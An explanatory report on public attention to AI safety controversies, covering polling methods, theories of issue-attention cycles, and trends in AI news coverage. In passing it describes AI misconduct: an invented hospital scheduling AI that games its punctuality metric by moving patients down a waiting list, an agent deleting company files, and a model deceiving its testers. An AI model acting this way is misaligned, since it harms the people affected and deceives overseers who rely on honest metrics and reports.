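# Public Attention to AI Safety Controversies

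## What it means for a controversy to reach the public

An AI safety controversy is a public dispute over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the company behind it or a rule about it is safe enough. Some begin with an incident, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice or an automated agent deleting a company's files. Others begin when a company falls out with a government or with its own staff, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, did with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. Still others begin when prominent scientists publish a warning about where the technology is heading, or when legislators propose a rule that companies and campaigners fight over. These four kinds overlap, since an incident can prompt a warning and a warning can prompt a bill.

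The people who follow these disputes most closely are the officials, company staff, researchers, lobbyists and specialist journalists who take part in them or track them for work. "Elite" here means these people, whatever their income or schooling. A wealthy surgeon who has never read about an AI bill belongs to the general public on this subject, while the junior aide who drafted the bill belongs to the elite. An elite dispute is one followed mainly by the elite, and the attention gap is the difference between their attention and everyone else's.

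### Five things that "reaching the public" can mean

People who talk about a story "breaking through" tend to mix up several things. In an invented case that helps separate them, a software company called Corvane sells hospitals an AI program that schedules operations. An engineer leaks emails showing that Corvane released the program after its own testers had caught it pushing some patients down the waiting list to improve its punctuality figures. The story leads the evening news for two days, a Senate committee holds a hearing, and a pollster then surveys the country.

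Suppose 60% of adults tell a pollster they have heard about the Corvane dispute. Awareness means having heard of a particular event or dispute, however little one knows about it, so by this measure Corvane is a national story. Knowledge means being able to say what the dispute was about. The pollster finds that only 8% can connect Corvane with waiting lists, and many of the rest think that hackers stole patient records.

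The pollster also asks whether people worry about AI in hospitals, and 70% say yes. This is concern, the worry people report when asked. That worry may have nothing to do with Corvane, because many people who missed the story would also say yes. When the pollster asks for the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% mention AI. So the controversy fails on priority, which is how highly a person ranks an issue against others. The remaining measure is action, such as switching products, complaining to a representative or changing a vote. Patients do not choose their hospital's scheduling software, so even furious patients have little they can switch.

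These measures don't always rise in order. Concern can come before awareness, and people can drop a product because a friend did, without knowing why. The largest number also isn't always the most important. If three hospital chains cancel their contracts, that will affect Corvane more than the 60%. The usual mistake is to treat a high score on one measure as evidence of a high score on another. For example, a senator might see the 60% and the 70% and wrongly conclude that the country was outraged about Corvane.

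### How pollsters ask

Most evidence on this comes from surveys, and the form of the question determines which of the five a survey measures. To measure awareness, pollsters usually name the subject and ask how much people have heard about it. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults in February how much they had heard or read about AI, and offered the answers "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". Combining the first two answers groups people who glimpsed a headline with people who read every article.

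In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey showed 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was in the news that spring, and 47% said they had heard of the company. But the researchers asked no follow-up question, so we can't tell how many knew the name from the dispute and how many from using Claude.

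Other pollsters ask how closely people have followed the news. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about news of the US government's AI programs, 15% said they had followed it "very closely" and 38% "somewhat closely". A majority seems high for so specialised a subject, but "somewhat closely" has no fixed meaning and respondents are estimating their own attention.

Polls that ask people to rate their own knowledge measure confidence. Quinnipiac (2026), a university poll, found that 45% of adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. To measure knowledge, a pollster has to test people, for instance by asking them to explain a dispute in their own words, and have someone grade the answers.

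The wording of a survey question about concern can easily bias the answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Support fell to 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Answers to a question about AI would probably shift in a similar way, depending on whether it mentions medical research or weapons. Agree-or-disagree statements add another bias, because less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever they read.

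For measuring priority, the choice between a prompted and an open-ended question matters most. A prompted question names the issue, while an open-ended one leaves respondents to bring it up. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the question listed five issues, including the economy, 58% chose the economy. When it had no list, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who saw the list.

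A poll that lists AI among the country's problems will probably find more people choosing it than a poll that asks people to name a problem themselves. Neither result is the true one. The open-ended question captures what is already on people's minds, but misses those who would rank AI high if reminded of it. Question order also matters, because asking several questions about AI before asking for the most important problem makes people more likely to name AI.

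Action is the hardest of the five to measure with a survey, because people overstate how likely they are to do things that reflect well on them, such as voting. Sales figures and election returns are better evidence where they exist.

### Who answers, and how precise the answers are

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there to take surveys regularly. For an opt-in panel, they recruit volunteers through online advertisements or by offering rewards. In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each type, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. Its report *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives average errors of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and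 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

Much of the extra error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything to finish quickly and collect the reward. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2% on the probability panels. In an experiment in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. This matters a good deal for surveys of awareness, which count the people who say yes, they have heard of something. Careless yeses could account for most of the measured awareness of an obscure event, though they will barely change the figure for a famous one.

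Statistical adjustment does not reliably fix the problem, according to a review of the research by Langer Research Associates (2026). The problem may also be growing, as Pew's researchers now regard opt-in surveys as increasingly vulnerable to AI-driven fraud (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

Even a good probability panel may make the public look more attentive than it is. All three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the actual figure. Pew attributes this to the panels having too many politically and civically engaged people, who presumably follow the news more than others do.

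Then there is plain luck in who gets picked. The margin of error is what Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call a poll's "wiggle room", the range within which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people in the sample, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that confidence level in terms of repetition: if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value.

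Suppose half of a sample of 1,277 people have heard of some event, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,277 gives 0.000196, whose square root is 0.0140, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.027. The margin of error is 2.7 points, or about 3, so the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%.

Real margins are usually somewhat wider because pollsters give extra weight to the kinds of people they found hard to reach, which makes the results more variable. Statisticians call the size of this increase the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in the summer of 2026. The simple formula gives 2.7 points for that survey too, but the design effect was 1.67. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5, the margin Annenberg reports.

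The margin of error is much larger for subgroups. In a May 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), it was 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults and 8.7 points for the 219 independents among them, so an eight-point gap between independents and Democrats could easily be due to chance. Likewise, if awareness of a dispute goes from 30% to 33% between two polls of 1,277 people, the rise is within the margin of error.

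### Claiming to have heard of things that do not exist

A survey's margin of error does not account for mistakes in what people report about themselves. One such mistake is overclaiming, which means saying that one has heard of or followed something when one has not. The clearest way to detect it is to ask about something that does not exist.

The polling company YouGov asked people in Britain whether the Public Affairs Act 1975, which does not exist, should be repealed. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% supported repeal and 9% opposed it. Men were twice as likely as women to take a side. YouGov was repeating an experiment that researchers at the University of Cincinnati ran in the 1980s, also with a fictitious topic.

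The 18% of Britons who offered an opinion probably did not answer at random. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), a separate British study, found that respondents worked out what the question probably meant and then answered based on their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on an invented issue, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Stated interest in politics is therefore a poor guide to who has been paying attention, which is a problem for survey questions that ask "how closely have you followed" an issue.

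Other tests have had much better results. Alvarez and colleagues added an invented company called Moros to their list of ten real ones, and only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it. The task probably explains the difference from YouGov's 18%. Respondents don't have to tick a name on a list, and they have no reason to guess that they know "Moros". A question about repealing an Act implies that the Act exists, and its title sounds like that of any other Act.

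Some pollsters now use invented names to filter respondents. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,015 adults in October, the polling company Ipsos removed everyone who claimed to use a fictitious AI service. This removes careless respondents, but not attentive people who sincerely but wrongly believe they have heard of a real event.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for that kind of error in early 2025 by asking about 5,600 American adults about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Although 12% said they had heard of it, Rethink Priorities used their explanations to put genuine awareness among all respondents at around 1%. That standard is strict, because people can have heard of something without being able to explain it, so the true figure is presumably between the two. The two ordinary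 words in the name may also have made the movement sound more familiar than it was.

False claims of having heard about an event distort a poll more when the event is little known. Suppose one in ten of the people who missed a story claim to have heard of it. If 60% really did hear of it, the poll will show 64%, which is a small error. If only 5% did, the poll will show 14.5%, and most of the people in that group will not have heard of it.

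### Converse and the unsettled opinion

Even honest survey answers may not reflect settled opinions. The American political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He used interviews that put the same policy questions to the same people about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side from one interview to the next, when ten in twenty would have done so by tossing a coin. He estimated eighteen in twenty for members of Congress, though he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews.

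Converse rejected the idea that people's answers were unstable because they were changing their minds. If opinions drift, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because less time has passed. He found that the first answer predicted the third just as well. The only plausible explanation he could find was that the population was split between a core whose opinions never moved and a remainder who answered at random. He tested this model on a question about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power, and it fit almost perfectly. It fit other questions less exactly, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

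On the strict version of this model, thirteen in twenty implies that about 30% of people had a settled view, because those 30% plus half of the other 70% make 65%. If the settled 30% favoured some AI rule by four to one and everyone else answered by coin toss, a poll would find 59% in favour, and most of that majority would have no view.

The main reply is that vague questions make people's answers unstable. Someone whose outlook hasn't changed may read a vague question one way in one interview and another way two years later, and so answer differently. If so, pollsters should ask several questions on a subject and average the answers, which should show a steadier opinion.

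Converse had anticipated this objection. He picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, and found that their answers to the same questions were far steadier, nearly as steady as their party loyalties. He argued that a question that works well for one group and fails for another cannot be faulty in itself. His argument is good but not decisive, because people who care about a subject are also better at working out what a vague question about it means. Sturgis and Smith's results also count against the coin-toss part of the theory, since people with no settled view still rely on party and on the question's wording. Their answers can therefore all lean the same way, so a lopsided poll result doesn't prove that opinion is firm.

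The instability Converse found in people's opinions was worst on matters remote from daily life and mildest on those close to home, such as jobs. A dispute over how to test AI models before release seems to be one of the remote matters. Converse thought the public consisted of many "issue publics", groups who care about one subject and may ignore the next. None of the eight he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%. In his account, only members of an issue public write letters or change their votes over the issue. An AI controversy could therefore reach everyone likely to act on it even if a national poll found that hardly anybody had noticed it.

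## Models of how public issues gain and lose attention

Converse's concept of issue publics describes attention at a single moment, when a few people follow a subject closely and most ignore it. Occasionally a subject spreads beyond its small public, and nearly everybody has a view on it for some months before most of them stop thinking about it. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have offered rival explanations for this, which lead to different expectations about AI safety. The best known is by the American economist Anthony Downs.

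### Downs's cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked why Americans had become so worried about pollution so quickly when pollution itself had changed much less. He concluded that public alarm over most domestic problems follows a regular course, in which interest rises suddenly, then fades as people realize the cost of solving the problem. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

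In the pre-problem stage, some experts or campaigners are already alarmed by a bad condition that the public hasn't noticed. Downs added that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than after the public takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples.

Then a dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes the public aware of the problem. People are alarmed but also cheerfully confident that the country can fix it quickly. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of seeing obstacles as external to society, and therefore removable with enough effort and without reordering society itself.

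In the third stage, people gradually realise that a solution would take money and require sacrifices from large groups, who benefit from arrangements that help cause the problem. For example, cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let millions of Americans get around.

Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time the public is usually becoming alarmed about another problem, which attracts attention because it is new.

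The last stage, the post-problem stage, is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement tend to survive, so problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than problems the public has yet to discover. The Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty of the 1960s, was still running when Downs wrote, although the public had moved on.

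For AI safety, Downs's account would mean that a controversy most people forget within a month can still matter if it leaves behind a law or a testing agency. Downs also thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed, which fits AI safety poorly. AI systems become more capable every few months, so the hazards researchers warn about could still be growing when the public gets bored.

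### Whether AI safety meets Downs's conditions

Downs listed three features that problems passing through the cycle generally share. Most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as a minority does. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

Anthony Downs roughly estimated that the minority suffering from a problem is usually less than 15% of the population. The best evidence that AI safety fits this pattern comes from polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a powerful model from Anthropic. Researchers expect cyberattacks to be among the first harms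 from such models, so a rise would have been an early sign of AI harm reaching ordinary people.

"No detectable increase" does not rule out a small one. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI in March, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. If the later polls were about the same size, the margin of error on the change between two of them is 2.2 × √2, or about 3.1 points. Polls of that size could easily miss a rise of two points, which would mean over five million more victims.

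The case against starts with how common scams are. In a spring survey of 4,682 adults for Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 91% had encountered at least one attempted scam or cyberattack, and 17% had lost money to one, slightly above Downs's 15%. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* gives the same 17% from a separate poll in February. When Pew Research Center asked 9,397 adults in 2025 about six kinds of online scam or attack, 73% had experienced at least one, and 32% had done so within the past year. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* attributes a steep rise in such crimes to AI.

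These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because they count scams of every kind, including many that involved no AI, and lifetime totals can't show a recent rise. Most of the losses were also modest. In the Consumer Reports survey, the median was $235, and about two in five victims got their money back. People who lose money to a fake invoice presumably blame the scammer and may never learn whether a language model wrote it.

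Downs's condition seems to hold for now, but he did not consider a problem of this kind. Many AI safety researchers worry mostly about a future catastrophe that would harm nearly everyone but has so far harmed nobody. Fear may hold people's attention as well as suffering does, and many Americans are afraid of what AI could do. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reported that 53% worried in June that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. But neither fear is about whether a company tested its model properly.

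It is easier to show that AI benefits many people or a powerful few. In the March poll, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21% had used Google's Gemini, and the companies selling these systems are among the richest in the world. Downs's condition requires only one of the two groups to benefit, so on a plain reading it holds.

It is less clear that AI's benefits would produce the disillusion of Downs's third stage. To reduce smog, drivers had to drive less or pay more for their cars. A rule that makes companies test models before release would require time and money from the companies, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails might never notice it. Many users also don't feel that they benefit from AI. Most respondents in an October poll said AI was bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). If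 voters don't expect to give anything up for a solution, they have less reason to drop the subject. A pause in AI development would be different because users would lose the improvements they expect.

The condition about excitement is the hardest to judge. In Downs's example, the public thought about the causes of riots while television networks showed them every night, and interest fell sharply when the coverage stopped. Most AI safety controversies offer very little to film. When someone disputes a test result or a legislator changes the definition of a "covered model", people who don't follow the subject for work soon lose interest.

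On the other hand, AI itself is exciting, and companies keep renewing the excitement by releasing new systems. Because the subject changes every few months, the public could take a long time to reach the boredom of the fourth stage. But each new model may also draw attention away from disputes about older ones.

Downs expected worry about the environment to fade more slowly than most worries because pollution threatened almost everybody, the public could blame a small group of rich and powerful polluters, and the word "environment" was vague enough to cover many complaints. AI also has a small group of rich companies to blame, and "AI safety" is about as vague, but AI has no harm as visible as smog.

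### What tests of the cycle have found

Downs offered his cycle as an impression, without measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he was also unclear about which problems it covers. He applies it to most key domestic problems, then writes three pages later that not all major problems go through it. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the cycle did not apply to a problem that never faded.

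To test it, they counted 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted the changes by policy area and decade, and separated new organisations from replacements and abolitions. Reorganising an agency often takes a law, so it is a reasonable sign that politicians were paying attention, although it is weak evidence of attention among ordinary people.

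Nearly every policy area had a clear peak, and the peaks fell in different decades. Defence had 61% of its changes in the 1940s, and the environment had 67% in the 1970s. Natural resources fit the cycle poorly, with 26% in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and a second peak of 29% in the 1970s. Changes were most frequent during or just after the height of public concern about a subject.

Peters and Hogwood also confirmed that activity tends to stay higher after a peak than it was before. In five areas where they could compare, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade. Defence went from 13 changes in the 1930s to 250 in the 1940s, and still had 81 in the 1950s. The average leaves out areas that peaked in the 1930s because the data did not go back far enough to show earlier activity. One of them, public works, fell from 16 changes in the 1930s to one in the 1960s and none after that, so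 activity can also stop completely after a peak.

Polls on pollution, Downs's own example, show that an issue can lose priority while people remain concerned about it. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American environmental institute, reviewed a decade of these polls in the 1970s. When pollsters asked an open-ended question about the country's biggest problems, pollution had largely disappeared from the answers, as Downs would have expected. Yet Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* also records that the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% to 66%. By January 1996 the environment ranked fourteenth on a list of fifteen national problems, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*. In an open-ended poll that May, it did not make the list.

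In a 2015 review of Downs's article, Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith set out further criticisms. Downs treated each issue separately, although attention to one can raise or suppress attention to another. His model also had too many stages, and he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. The first criticism matters most for AI. Worry about jobs or children could draw people into disputes about safety testing, or it could use up the attention they have for AI.

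In *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) examined whether newspapers covered such issues in cycles or in sudden jumps. The cycle does not seem to explain the whole pattern. *Media coverage, attention cycles and the governance of plastics pollution*, a literature review, concludes that heavier coverage of plastics pollution encouraged more public engagement with the problem.

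### News coverage and direct experience

Downs thought the cycle came partly from how the media deal with the public, but he did not study coverage. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw did, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided registered voters to name the main problems facing the country, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and measured how much emphasis newspapers, magazines and television news gave each main campaign issue. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' emphasis was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

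McCombs and Shaw used the term agenda-setting for the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. On this account, weeks of stories about an AI dispute could make people consider AI a more important problem without making them favour either side.

The correlation of 0.967 is less conclusive than it looks. It was based on only a handful of issues, and it describes the voters as a group, so it doesn't show that any individual voter took their priorities from the news. Editors may also have been printing what they thought readers cared about. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder addressed this objection in 1982. They showed people evening news programmes that they had secretly edited, and viewers who saw added stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.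 So news can change people's priorities, at least in an experiment and for a short time.

Harold Zucker argued in 1978 that news coverage influences public opinion less on issues people can observe for themselves. People notice when food becomes expensive, so coverage of prices adds little. On issues outside daily life, the news is nearly the only source of information, so coverage can lead opinion. Zucker compared television coverage with poll results over several years and found that coverage led opinion on pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not on the cost of living, unemployment or crime.

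By Zucker's reasoning, "AI safety" covers two kinds of issue. Almost nobody has direct experience of a model deceiving its testers, so public interest in such a story should rise and fall with coverage. But a parent who has watched a child talk to a chatbot for hours already has an opinion about chatbots. Zucker's account is also compatible with Downs's. When few people suffer from a problem, coverage can do more to draw attention to it, and people have less reason to keep thinking about it once coverage stops.

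### Limited space

Agenda-setting theory starts from what the news covers and does not explain why it covers one problem and not another. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that problems compete for space in many separate "public arenas", including newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, charities and research institutes. Each arena can carry only so much, because a news bulletin has a fixed number of minutes and a committee can hold only so many hearings. According to Big Think's summary of their view, most social problems never reach public attention.

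Public issues that gain attention tend to be dramatic and new, fit the culture's existing concerns, and have influential sponsors. They lose attention when the drama becomes repetitive, so their promoters must keep finding new ways to present them. Attention in one arena, such as the press or a legislature, also brings attention in others. For example, reporters cover a hearing, and a legislator reads the coverage and calls another hearing.

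Hilgartner and Bosk meant their model partly as a correction to theories in which every problem passes through a fixed order of stages. In their account, a problem can rise, stall or return several times, depending on what else is competing for attention. A leak from an AI company might get no attention in the week of a hurricane but a great deal in a week with little other news.

AI safety controversies also compete with other AI stories. If an editor wants one AI item a day, a dispute about model testing has to beat a story about job losses or a new data centre. Coverage of AI could therefore grow while coverage of safety shrinks. The model's weakness is that almost any issue that gained attention looks dramatic in hindsight. Testing the model properly would require measuring how dramatic issues are in advance.

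### Conflicts that spread

Issues reach newspapers and hearings because someone brings them there, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider was most interested in who wants the public involved. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he compared politics to a street fight that two people start but onlookers usually decide, because they can outweigh either fighter once they join in. The losing fighter therefore has every reason to call them in, while the winner would like them to stay out.

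Cobb and Elder (1971), who studied how issues get onto the political agenda, noted that most people show little interest in public affairs and few take an active part. The losing side in a dispute therefore has many potential allies, though most of them will be hard to mobilize.

In the invented Corvane case, the engineer had presumably lost an argument inside the company before leaking the emails. A researcher who resigns and gives interviews is also bringing a dispute to a wider audience, as is a company that takes a quarrel with the Department of Defense to the press. Their opponents benefit from describing the matter as technical or already in hand. If Schattschneider was right, the disputes that reach the public are a biased sample, limited to those in which somebody was losing and had the means to be heard. A dispute that both sides were content to settle privately would not appear.

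The argument has limits, since appeals to the public can fail to attract attention, and even a winning side may seek publicity if it expects the public to agree with it. Widening a conflict is also risky for the losing side, because newcomers bring their own interests. For example, a safety researcher who wants stricter tests may find that new allies mainly want to stop a data centre.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed Schattschneider's idea into a theory of whole policy areas in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They later described it as an attempt to combine "peaceful incrementalism and jarring change", which scholars had treated separately. For long periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts runs a subject, and policy hardly changes. The group keeps outsiders away by presenting the subject as solved, dull or too technical for them. Legislators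 can attend to only a few things at a time, so they are happy to leave it alone.

Such an arrangement collapsed in American nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, a joint committee of Congress, and the reactor companies controlled nuclear policy, and most people associated nuclear power with cheap, modern electricity. From the late 1960s critics questioned its safety. Other congressional committees, state regulators and courts took up the issue, and each gave the critics another chance at publicity, which drew in still more institutions. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

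Like Downs, Baumgartner and Jones expect sudden surges of attention, but they put more weight on who has the power to decide afterwards. In their account, a surge of enthusiasm, as Downs described, leads governments to create new agencies to handle the issue, while a surge of criticism, as Schattschneider described, breaks up the group in charge. Both could happen with AI, since a government might set up a body to promote it during one surge and face a backlash against that body in the next.

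A technology can also attract little controversy for decades, as genetically modified crops did in the United States. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) examines 25 years of American newspaper coverage of these crops, which remained relatively uncontroversial there. Nisbet and Huge argue that power in policymaking depends partly on controlling how much media attention an issue gets while framing it favourably. Coverage both reflects and shapes who makes decisions and in which forum. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because shoppers rarely know when they are eating a modified crop, while people who use chatbots can see how they behave. It fits better for AI that the public doesn't see, such as in hiring or hospital scheduling.

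### Party leaders

The public may take sides in a controversy as well as pay attention to it. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how people take sides when they know little about the subject. They take in messages from politicians and the news, and reject those that clash with their values if they notice the clash. They usually recognize a clash by who is speaking. When polled, they base their answers on whatever comes to mind first. This resembles Converse's account of unsettled opinion, though Zaller's respondents answer less randomly.

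The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a message comes from the other party's leaders. Inattentive people receive it 10% of the time and accept it 90% of the time, so 9% change their minds. Very attentive people receive it 90% of the time but accept it only 20% of the time, so 18% change their minds. Moderately attentive people receive it 50% of the time and accept it 60% of the time, so 30% change their minds. This group changes most because its members hear the message without always recognising where it came from.

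Attentive people of both parties move towards the same view when party leaders agree. When leaders disagree, their attentive followers split, while people who pay little attention hardly change their views. On this theory, AI safety would become a partisan issue only after leading politicians took opposite sides, and the split would appear first among people who follow politics closely.

Democrats and Republicans already differ on one AI question. In the June poll that The Star reported, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI would take a job in their household. This gap doesn't confirm Zaller's account, since the parties' voters also differ in education and in the work they do. Cavari and Freedman found that people's priorities depend mostly on events, the political environment and how the media and politicians present issues, and that most groups tend to share the same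 priorities at a given time. Priorities are also less tied to ideology than positions are, so a party leader might change which rule people favour without changing how much they care about AI.

### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, uses rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan to examine who shapes policy when the public pays little attention. Takeovers matter greatly to company managers, but few voters think about them. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right.

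Culpepper used the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues few voters follow, where organised business tends to win. He argued that politicians have little reason to spend time learning a complicated subject that voters ignore, because it will win them no votes. Managers already have the expertise and the lobbyists, they often sit on the committees that draft the rules, and journalists rely on them to explain what is at stake. In some countries, however, executive pay angered the public. Politicians could then gain by opposing managers, and expertise gave managers much less of an advantage.

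By this reasoning, AI companies would do better to pursue technical standards and private talks than public fights, and should expect their influence to fall as more voters pay attention. But the managers Culpepper studied largely wanted the same thing, while AI companies disagree about regulation, sometimes in public. A company that loses in private could try to draw the public into the dispute, as Schattschneider argues losers do. An issue may also get enough attention for politicians to give speeches about it, but not enough for them to learn what the bill contains.

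### What each model leads one to expect

Several of these models can be right at once. For example, news coverage may drive the public's priorities for a while as the losing side of a dispute feeds stories to reporters. The models conflict most clearly over who starts a burst of attention and what happens after it. For each model, the table lists an expectation about AI safety controversies and an observation that would count against it.

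| Model | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs, issue-attention cycle | Attention jumps after a dramatic event, falls as people see the cost of a solution, and settles above its starting level | AI safety ranks high in open-ended polls for many years although few people suffer harm, or interest collapses before anyone has learned the costs |
| McCombs and Shaw, agenda-setting | AI rises and falls among people's priorities shortly after its share of the news does | Months of heavy coverage leave priorities unchanged, or priorities rise first and coverage follows |
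| Zucker, direct experience | Coverage moves opinion on remote matters such as model testing, and much less on scams or chatbots | Coverage moves opinion just as much on matters that people know first-hand |
| Hilgartner and Bosk, limited space | A controversy does well when it is dramatic and competing news is weak, and a war or an election pushes it out | AI safety keeps its place in the news through several larger crises |
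| Schattschneider, spreading conflict | The side that is losing in private takes the dispute to the public, while the other side calls it technical | Winners do most of the publicising, and losers usually keep quiet |
| Baumgartner and Jones, stability and bursts | Policy barely moves for years, then a surge of attention changes who makes the decisions | Policy changes steadily as attention grows, or a large surge leaves the same people in charge |
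| Zaller, cues from party leaders | Voters split by party after their leaders do, and attentive voters split most | Voters split while their leaders agree, or inattentive voters split most |
| Culpepper, quiet politics | Companies get most of what they want on rules that few voters follow, and lose ground as more voters notice | Companies regularly lose on obscure rules, or win just as often on rules that many voters follow |

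## How the news media cover AI safety

In nearly all of these models, the news media help bring an issue to the public's attention or let it fade. To apply the models to AI safety, we therefore need to know how much journalists write about it, whom they quote and how many people see the coverage. Researchers have counted AI articles in some detail, but they have seldom counted articles about safety separately, and they know much less about the readers.

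### The growth of AI coverage

Newspapers paid little attention to AI until about 2016. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and *New York Post* for articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They closely read a sample of 399 articles, drawn in proportion to the number each paper published each year. Four of the 399 came from 2009, and about 140 from the first eight and a half months of 2018.

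In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. The number rose from 2016 to 2019, then fell. A far larger surge followed in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission and the European Parliament, collected 293,729 articles about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that mainstream outlets around the world published online between January 2022 and July 2025. The monthly count stayed below 1,000 throughout 2022 and had grown twelvefold by June 2023. Coverage peaked several times, including in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024, mostly when companies released new models or governments took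 up regulation.

By March 2025 the count had nearly halved. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues do not state the comparison month, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. If it was June 2023, coverage nearly halved in 21 months, to around six times its 2022 level. If it was a later peak, the decline was faster. Part of the decline may also come from a change in wording, since a count of articles about "generative AI" could miss some by reporters who now write only "AI".

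Two other counts show a similar pattern. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* tracks 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages over the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and finds a burst of interest in the novelty followed by steadier coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage jumped in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined towards mid-2025.

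Attention to AI decayed after its peaks, over months rather than days, and settled well above its starting level, as Downs would have expected. The repeated peaks look more like Hilgartner and Bosk's account, in which an issue can rise and stall several times. But these counts are of AI coverage in general, so they don't measure how long reporters stay with a particular safety controversy, which is probably a much shorter time.

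In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, says that follow-up reporting is missing. Companies keep announcing new products, and journalists move on before anyone can find out whether the last one worked. An accident that makes headlines might therefore get very little coverage months later, when investigators explain what caused it.

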